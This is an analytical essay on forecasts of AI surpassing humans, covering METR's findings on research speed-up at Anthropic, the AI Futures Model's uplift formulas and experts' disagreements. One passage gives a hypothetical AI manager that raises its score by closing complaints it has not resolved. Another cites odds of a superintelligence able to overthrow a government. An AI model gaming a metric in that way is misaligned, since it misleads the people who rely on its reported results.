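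If each step is instead twice as hard as the last, progress stays steady at 12 months per step. If the AI from each step makes research only 1.5 times as fast while the difficulty doubles, the next two steps take 16 and 21 months, so progress slows even though AI becomes more useful each time.

METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing power, both for training models and for running experiments. It saw no evidence that any of these would seriously hold back Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these limits, so outsiders can't see how close any of them might be.

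Computing power seems the most likely limit, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. Kwa estimates that computing power for AI is tripling each year, which under Greenblatt's formula multiplies total research input by about 1.6 even with no change in labour. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and the uplift on research labour reached 3.5x, total research input would grow 5.1x under the formula. Progress is unlikely to speed up by that much. Computing power also grew quickly before October 2025 without doubling the pace of progress, presumably because much of the extra input went into finding harder improvements.

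METR recently saw signs that several growth rates had risen again, which suggests some further acceleration, and it considers even faster progress a significant risk. But a year of measurements covering only a few models cannot show whether AI's contribution will keep growing faster than the difficulty of the research. People also still direct most of that research. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, so a company that wants to go much faster still has to wait for the people who can.

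## How do models turn a speed-up into a date?

Forecasters were modelling when AI would surpass humans well before anyone could measure its effect on research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system with similar abilities. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The median date was around 2050. Tom Davidson, then at the same organisation, added a factor Cotra had left out, AI's own help with research. In Davidson's 2023 growth model, AI increasingly takes over the work of improving chips and algorithms, so each advance helps bring about the next. Davidson had to guess how much AI would help, but forecasters in 2026 can start from estimates of how much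 it already does.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and has revised it several times since. The model simulates research at a leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and its software needs only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. The simulation converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

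As the score rises, AI agents do more of the company's coding, so it can run experiments sooner. The agents also develop better research taste, so the company learns more from each experiment. Taste matters a lot in these simulations. The project's forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is roughly four times as valuable as a median researcher's.

The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient. This raises effective compute, so the next AI system is better at both coding and choosing experiments. Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because improvements get harder to find and experiments still need chips. The company must also train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The project added this delay to its model in August, which made very fast progress less likely in the model's forecasts.

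Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims about this loop. The first is that AI will soon do all of AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, which requires the loop to speed itself up even if the company gets no more chips. Davidson thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are strong evidence for the first claim and moderate evidence for the second.

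Nobody knows the right value for most of the model's inputs, so each forecaster gives a range. The computer runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The share of runs that reach a milestone by a given date is the model's probability of reaching it by then.

### Extrapolating uplift

One of the hardest inputs to choose is how capable an AI system must be to count as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project originally set this level with METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which the project said was because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He estimated then that the horizon was doubling every four months, and at that rate this change alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

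Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method based on uplift instead. It takes the current coding uplift at AI companies, estimates how fast it is growing, and extends the trend to the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1x means that AI isn't helping at all. In the simplest version, this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

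months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Here *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*₁ is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and *d* is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a coding uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they would take about 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Coding uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June 2027 and 9x in November 2027.

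The task-share formula helps explain why the target is 20x rather than something much higher. If AI did its share of the coding instantly, an uplift of 2x would mean it did half of the work, and 20x would mean it did 95%. At 20x, people would do so little of the coding that the company might well prefer to lose them than lose the AI. The full model puts the median uplift at 32x, but the forecasters lowered the target to 20x because an AI system can replace programmers even if it does some tasks less efficiently than they do. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds only three or four months to the forecast.

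### How much the inputs matter

The table shows the wait from August 2026 until an uplift of 20x, for various starting points and growth rates.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
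| 2x | 4.25 | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The dates run from spring 2027 to autumn 2031. The two lowest starting points come from METR's follow-up trial, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound because of the trial's selection effects. The highest comes from Anthropic's staff survey in the spring. Kokotajlo also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research work, which would probably mean a higher figure for coding alone. The 2x is a judgement about how to weigh these sources.

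When uplift is near 1x, small differences can change the date a lot. Programmers would hardly notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but it moves the date by almost a year because uplift minus one is five times as large at 1.2x. If the true uplift were 1x or below, as it was in METR's 2025 trial, the formula would give no date. METR's follow-up couldn't rule that out either, so this method needs other evidence that AI is already a substantial help.

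OpenAI has since asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the uplift on research labour is about 1.7x. The answer about computing power implies only about 1.3x under Greenblatt's formula. The trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the gain is real and that 2x for coding is a reasonable guess.

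The growth rate is harder to estimate, and an error in it affects every doubling. At Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold in about seven months, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the second figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

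The two Anthropic figures aren't very comparable. The first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by staff would affect the growth rate only if the exaggeration had increased a lot, but it may have. If 1.25x was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2x rather than 4x, uplift minus one doubled only twice. The doubling time would then be 3.5 months without the correction for Mythos and about six months with it.

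In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents' median answers about the value of their work imply that uplift minus one doubled about every seven months in the year to March 2026. Their predictions for the following year imply a slower doubling time of about 20 months. The survey shows that most users don't expect the trend to accelerate, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's estimate, because the respondents mostly worked outside AI companies and value isn't the same as coding speed.

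The assumption of exponential growth matters even more. Suppose uplift instead grows linearly, rising by 1 every five months. Both versions predict 3x in January 2027. By June, the exponential version predicts 5x and the linear version 4x, a difference too small to measure reliably by surveying staff. But the exponential version reaches 20x in May 2028, while the linear version takes until early 2034.

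The full model makes growth somewhat faster than exponential, because the share of coding that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve that passes 100% instead of levelling off just below it. As the share approaches 100%, each percentage point adds more uplift than the last. Raising the share from 50% to 75% increases uplift from 2x to 4x, and raising it to 95% increases uplift to 20x. This is a good argument if the last tasks are only a little harder than the ones before them. If they require something quite different, such as knowing what a colleague meant by a vague request, uplift could stay at 5x or 10x for years.

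OpenAI found that its agents are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for the systems that run finished models, which suggests that AI's share of the work is growing unevenly. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, raises the related possibility that AI might become technically brilliant while its judgement and trustworthiness lag behind. He notes that these faults already limit uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them, but they could matter more as technical ability improves.

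### Time horizons and revenue

The project also keeps its older time-horizon method and has added one based on revenue. Each of the three methods sets the level of ability an Automated Coder needs, and the rest of the simulation predicts when AI will reach it.

Revenue can indicate coding ability because customers pay for AI that helps with real work, including work that benchmarks leave out. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. At 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold every year, as Anthropic's has for several years. The forecasters expect this growth to slow soon, and use a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year.

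They then have to guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. If revenue grew sixfold each year, it would take 15 months to reach ten times today's level and 31 months to reach a hundred times. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI ability, such as higher profit margins or a decision to use more chips for customers and fewer for research.

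Researchers can measure time horizons directly, but forecasters disagree about whether each doubling should come sooner than the last. Forecasters also have to assume that benchmark tasks are a guide to real ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that this assumption leads to forecasts that AI will be able to do year-long jobs by 2027, which OpenAI's internal data does not support.

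Each forecaster runs the simulation with each method separately, then combines the resulting dates in a weighted mixture. In a hypothetical example, uplift has half the weight and gives a 60% chance by some date, while the other two methods have a quarter each and give 40% and 50%. The combined chance is then 52.5%. The forecasters do give uplift the most weight, because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what its horizon or its owner's revenue would be. They also expect the growth of uplift minus one to be closer to exponential than the growth of the time horizon.

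All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same forecaster chose the targets for all of them and all depend on the same estimate of how fast AI is improving. If that estimate is too high, every method will give a date that is too early. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs.

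### The August forecasts

The forecasters don't simply publish what the simulation gives them. They adjust the dates for anything they think it leaves out. Lifland and colleagues gave these adjusted dates for an Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
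| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple formula's May 2028, partly because the full simulation lets AI help speed up progress along the way. Kokotajlo also moved the result one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in the project's *AI 2027* scenario.

Lifland moved the simulation's dates later, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed yet. An earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar coding milestone, and Lifland had moved the median to 2030 on instinct. By August 2026 that looked like the right decision. Lifland made a smaller correction this time because the new model had been tested more. Lifland was also cautious because the simulation assumes that companies' training data improves in step with their algorithms, which may be too optimistic if AI-generated data can't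 fully replace human data.

Halstead thought the simulation was too confident and lowered the estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These corrections are sensible, but they are judgements, so the final dates don't come from the model's equations alone.

The very late dates in the last column come partly from the model's structure. If AI hasn't automated coding by the mid-2030s, the growth of computing power and research staff will probably have slowed, so each further step takes longer. The AI Futures Project pointed out in a reply to a reader that bad news for AI progress could make its forecasts less certain as well as later, because the remaining probability would spread over many more years.

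### What changed in November

METR's report on Anthropic went against these forecasts within three months. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied an AI research acceleration of 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress, the August simulations had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

On 10 November, all of the project's forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to do an Automated Coder's job, so the August forecasts for the Automated Coder are out of date too. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder must have moved by at least two years, from January 2030 to the end of 2027 or earlier. The forecasters' estimates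 of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

They reached the new dates by comparing several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
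| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The August method assumes that uplift grows exponentially, which gives the latest date here. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that better software alone can keep speeding up progress.

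The earliest date needs the most care. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping the August model and discarding every simulation in which the acceleration didn't match 1.7x. This is a reasonable way to learn from new data if the model is right, but the model had just made a bad prediction. If the remaining runs are a few unusual cases out of thousands, their dates depend on whatever made them unusual. In the typical remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is believable for experiments with a clear score, but models have done much worse at judging research proposals. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been 1.2x in May, the date moved later.

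They have tested changes to the August model's inputs and structure but have not yet reached a strong conclusion about why it was wrong. One possibility is that METR's estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, AI itself would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2x, which would have been much less surprising. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz.

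Other forecasters also reacted strongly to METR's report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, more than two decades earlier than the 2020 model's date. Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. That concern seems fair, because most of the November methods rely on the same year of progress at one company, which makes their near-agreement on 2027 weaker evidence than it looks.

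### Forecasts that assume full speed

All of these dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Before August, the project's supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed they didn't. The forecasters now predict what would happen if AI were developed as fast as is technically feasible.

To estimate the actual date, a reader must therefore account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nothing slows development, and a 25% chance of being delayed beyond then by companies or governments. The overall chance of arrival by that date is 45% (75% of 60%), so the median date falls in 2028 or later.

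A small slowdown has already begun. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Dario Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

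The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the next model can presumably use what that research discovers. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can make one company lose its lead without much affecting when the first dangerous system appears.

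Restricting how companies use their models for research would make more difference. Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Those estimates generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

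## Why do informed people disagree about the date?

The people who disagree most about when AI will surpass humans mostly agree about what it can do now. They have seen the same benchmark results and read the same METR report on Anthropic. Yet some think AI could be better than people at nearly everything within a year or two, while others don't expect that until about 2040. Still others think the date matters less than how long firms and institutions take to change.

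### Who expects what

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. He judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. After METR's report on Anthropic, Greenblatt admitted he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, according to Rodriguez. Buck Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year.

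Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gives the same odds in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government. A one-in-three chance means a longer wait is still more likely, so neither Shlegeris nor Christiano is predicting superintelligence in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in this small, worried community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

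The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his forecast more than most. In a 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, and in early 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had improved at mathematics, though evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research also contributed.

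Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which better AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, and progress speeds up enormously before the process runs out. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Patel was surprised by how much they agreed on.

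A moderate difference in probability can move a median date by more than a decade. Suppose two forecasters agree that, without a software-only singularity, full automation is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 30 years from the start of 2029. They disagree only about the chance that such a singularity brings it before 2029. If that chance is 20%, the median falls in early 2040. At 40% it falls in 2034, and above 50% it falls before 2029.

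Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects fast but narrower progress (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). Lambert thinks models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, and that AI could automate much of pretraining research in two to three years. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't expect it to dramatically change the nature of the models.

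Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world. He has since founded a research lab to build models grounded in how the world works as well as how language describes it, according to the Observer. If language models lack something essential, nobody can extrapolate from their progress to the date AI will surpass humans, because that date depends on when someone finds what is missing.

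Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor reject the framing of the debate more than the dates. They first set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world through people and institutions. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than AI's abilities will. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement produces a sudden break.

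Some of the disputes behind these positions are about facts: whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work, whether AI can learn on the job, and whether a shortage of chips will hold back automated research. Whether physical work and institutions count is mostly a matter of definition. Whether anyone slows AI down depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

### From mathematics to everything else

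Patel first points to how suddenly AI became good at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel expects similarly sudden progress in other fields where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise thousands of times, and thinks AI research is one of them. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

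The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has automated proofs without showing that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved Navier–Stokes without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less. For mathematicians, a proof is often only a means to understanding. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, so trying thousands of variations could be very valuable even if nobody learns why the best one works.

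This is a good argument for faster AI research, but it doesn't show that the resulting models will be good at jobs that have no scoring rule. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into scores that a model can't cheat. For instance, a company could easily count how many customer complaints an AI manager closes, but the manager could raise that number by closing complaints it hadn't resolved.

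Patel answers that general methods spread beyond the tasks researchers used to test them. Researchers first built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems. A study that Patel commissioned also found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more, which they could do without being experts in medicine or law.

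AI's skills do carry over from one kind of work to another, as anyone who compares GPT-6 with GPT-3 can see, but much less evenly than its results in mathematics might suggest. In his interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson correctly predicted that it would be one more benchmark. Patel still describes GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems but unable to work as a video editor.

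For Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the few serious doubts left is whether AI's skills will generalise from tasks with checkable results to other tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90% and saw plenty of evidence that skills generalise. If they don't generalise far enough, Amodei expects AI that can do every checkable task but still falls short of the country of geniuses.

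*TASTE*, the test of judging research proposals, could provide useful evidence. People who doubt that skill carries over should expect earlier dates if models exceed the human score of 77% without training on similar comparisons. Patel should expect later dates if models keep solving famous problems through 2027 while their *TASTE* scores stay near chance.

### Learning on the job

A new video editor might need three rounds of corrections on the first video but none after six months, because they have learned what the client likes. An AI model usually can't improve this way. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it works, so it can use only the instructions, notes and examples it has at the time. If nobody records the client's preferences, it may still need three rounds on the hundredth video.

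Patel has argued for a year and a half that this weakness limits how much work AI can do, and still thinks so, but Patel's estimate of how long the weakness will last has changed. If automated researchers can make as much progress in a year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, they may well find a way for models to learn on the job. Kokotajlo makes the same argument about the large amounts of data that models need, and expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI research speeds up.

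Amodei is less sure that models need to learn as people do. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks what a model picks up from the text in front of it falls between human short-term and long-term memory. Companies also keep releasing better models, and Mowshowitz asks what would happen to what a model had learned on the job when its replacement arrived two months later. Longer notes and frequent new models might be enough for many jobs, particularly if one good set of notes can serve thousands of copies of a model.

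Automated researchers may not be able to solve the problem, because research is itself a job people learn over time. A good researcher remembers which kinds of experiment misled the team last year and which colleague's results to double-check. If AI can't take over research without the ability to learn this way, people will have to invent that ability themselves. Patel and Kokotajlo must therefore assume that AI can do enough of the research with its present ways of learning. LeCun's view would have much the same effect on the date, since a lab can't rely on an AI to discover an ingredient it needs to make discoveries. This reasoning may be too pessimistic, because many experiments are short and a computer can score them. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that humans would have little chance of competing with.

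Patel suggests testing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games. That would be impressive, but it would do little to settle the disagreement if the AI had practised each game for the equivalent of ten years. If it learned an unfamiliar game in about the time a person takes, and still played well the next week, people who think the ability to learn is what AI lacks would have to move their predicted dates earlier.

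### Would automated researchers run out of chips?

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith, quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher will do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI already works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop for nights or weekends. If a company's research labour rose fifty-fold while its computing power stayed the same, then by Greenblatt's rough formula, progress would be 8.6 times as fast. If running the automated researchers took half the chips, leaving half for experiments, the figure would fall to 6.3.

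The formula suggests that a very large acceleration would still be possible at first despite a shortage of chips, though nobody has tested it anywhere near such numbers. How long the acceleration could last depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's contribution to its own development would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. One of Naam's reasons was that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating, a claim that is harder to defend since METR's report. Smith summarises a different analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam adds that growth in spending and other inputs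 seems to explain much of the acceleration in their analysis, which leaves AI's own share uncertain.

Rising costs don't rule out a software-only singularity, because a company in a race will buy chips even when a cheaper method exists. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of its central idea. If improvements that good can go unnoticed for two years, thousands of tireless researchers might find many more without extra chips. But it is much easier to see that an idea was within reach after someone has found it.

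Narayanan raises a problem that more chips wouldn't solve. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. Narayanan thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models will tend to have similar ideas. Fifty copies of one model may explore far fewer ideas than fifty people would. Narayanan says it is too early to tell whether this will hurt the AI companies.

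The supply of chips is also limited. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Manufacturers could expand this quickly partly because they already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips. They can't repeat that switch once AI takes most of the output. People who think progress depends mainly on computing power therefore have a reason to expect progress to slow, while those who expect a software-only singularity think the timing of the slowdown could matter less.

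Anthropic's redactions also prolong this dispute. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic as saying the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who moved towards earlier dates, also wants far more and better evidence.

Better data could settle some of the disagreement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has begun to publish the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If OpenAI also published the computing power used for each model and its experiments, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from software. Software gains that kept speeding up while computing power for experiments stayed roughly flat would be strong evidence against Erdil's view. If the gains slowed whenever the growth in chips slowed, Kokotajlo would have to reconsider his.

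### Robots and institutions

Greenblatt and Erdil give different dates partly because they are predicting different events. Superintelligence, in the sense Greenblatt and Shlegeris care about, could exist in a single data centre, while full automation of the economy also requires enough machines to do physical work everywhere.

How quickly robots will improve is a question of fact, and even people who predict a late date expect progress. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If that happens, the difficulty of automating physical work will be a weaker reason to expect a long delay. Even then, factories would need to build millions of robots before robots changed much of the economy.

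The role of institutions is harder to determine. Narayanan argues that delegating a task to AI differs from automating it, and that automating every task in a process still doesn't automate the process. People can hand a task to AI once they can specify it well. They still have to do the work between tasks, such as noticing that two teams have made different assumptions, because that work is hard to specify in advance. Narayanan therefore expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every listed task in most office jobs.

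Narayanan uses programming as a precedent. A year ago, many people expected software output to grow enormously and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, and they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects the same when AI takes over most tasks in AI research.

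People who expect superintelligence soon can reasonably reply that engineers are still needed because AI can't yet do the work between tasks, but an AI better than people at everything would do that too. We can't tell from the AI of 2026 how institutions would respond to one that needed no human help. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove such bottlenecks, but disagree with them. The precedent of programming can't settle the disagreement, because it covers only tools that leave something for people to do.

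Adoption may also come in jumps. Smith points out that when a technology becomes good enough for a given use, firms in that industry often adopt it quickly, as happened with electric power and computer-controlled machines. An office might use AI lightly for years, then reorganise within months once a system could handle a whole process. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and finds the lack of visible disruption more puzzling as a result. One possible explanation, following Smith, is that AI is not yet good enough in many uses to trigger rapid adoption.

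Narayanan and Kapoor have made a prediction that could prove wrong. In *At a glance*, they list a June 2026 essay which argues that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. If by 2029 large companies were maintaining complicated products with almost no engineers and satisfying their customers, that would be strong evidence against the argument about work between tasks. If AI systems passed every test of expert ability and companies still employed about as many engineers as before, people who expect superintelligence to change everything within months should doubt that expectation. They might still be right that the crossover had happened by their own definition.

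### Will anyone slow down?

Christiano's odds, like the dates from Lifland and colleagues, assume no deliberate slowdown. A reader who compares these forecasts with one that allows for regulation may mistake a purely political disagreement for a technical one.

Some people in AI and politics seem willing to slow AI development. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, although ETV Bharat pointed out that Anthropic was speeding up at the time. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists among its references. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

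Christiano also worries that weak security would make a later slowdown harder. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it, and the company would lose its lead and the benefit of waiting. A developer that fears theft has a reason to keep going. Smith thinks that a complete halt is impossible because the advantages of going ahead are so large, and that a slowdown would achieve little. Halving the pace of progress might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

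With Smith's dates, the same policy also delays a late forecast more than an early one. Halving the pace adds two years to a two-year forecast but fourteen to a median of 2040. Forecasters with late dates should therefore pay more attention to politics, even though it is mostly people with early dates who argue about it.

Anthropic's short delay is weak evidence of what companies will do when they have a lot to lose by waiting. A second leading developer holding back a model for several months, while a rival was close behind, would be much better evidence that the dates will slip. So would an agreement between the United States and China that both could verify. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty may be necessary.

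### Same gains, different dates

Forecasters can disagree in all these ways and still agree on how much AI helps people today. Suppose they all accept that AI doubles the speed of experienced programmers and makes progress at the leading company 1.7 times as fast. They can still disagree about how much progress is left and what will happen to the pace. The table measures the remaining progress in years at the old pace, before AI was helping much, and counts from December 2026.

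| Progress still needed | Pace doubles every year | Pace stays at 1.7x | Pace soon returns to 1x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years at the old pace | September 2028 | Mid-2030 | End of 2032 |
| 30 years at the old pace | August 2030 | Mid-2044 | End of 2056 |

The dates are up to 28 years apart, although they all start from the same productivity gain. Someone who thinks today's methods need only refinement might choose the first row, while someone who agrees with LeCun might choose the second. The columns roughly follow the argument about chips and diminishing returns. If the pace keeps doubling, AI would take only two more years to make five times as much progress, which is why people who expect a strong feedback loop worry less about what AI still can't do.

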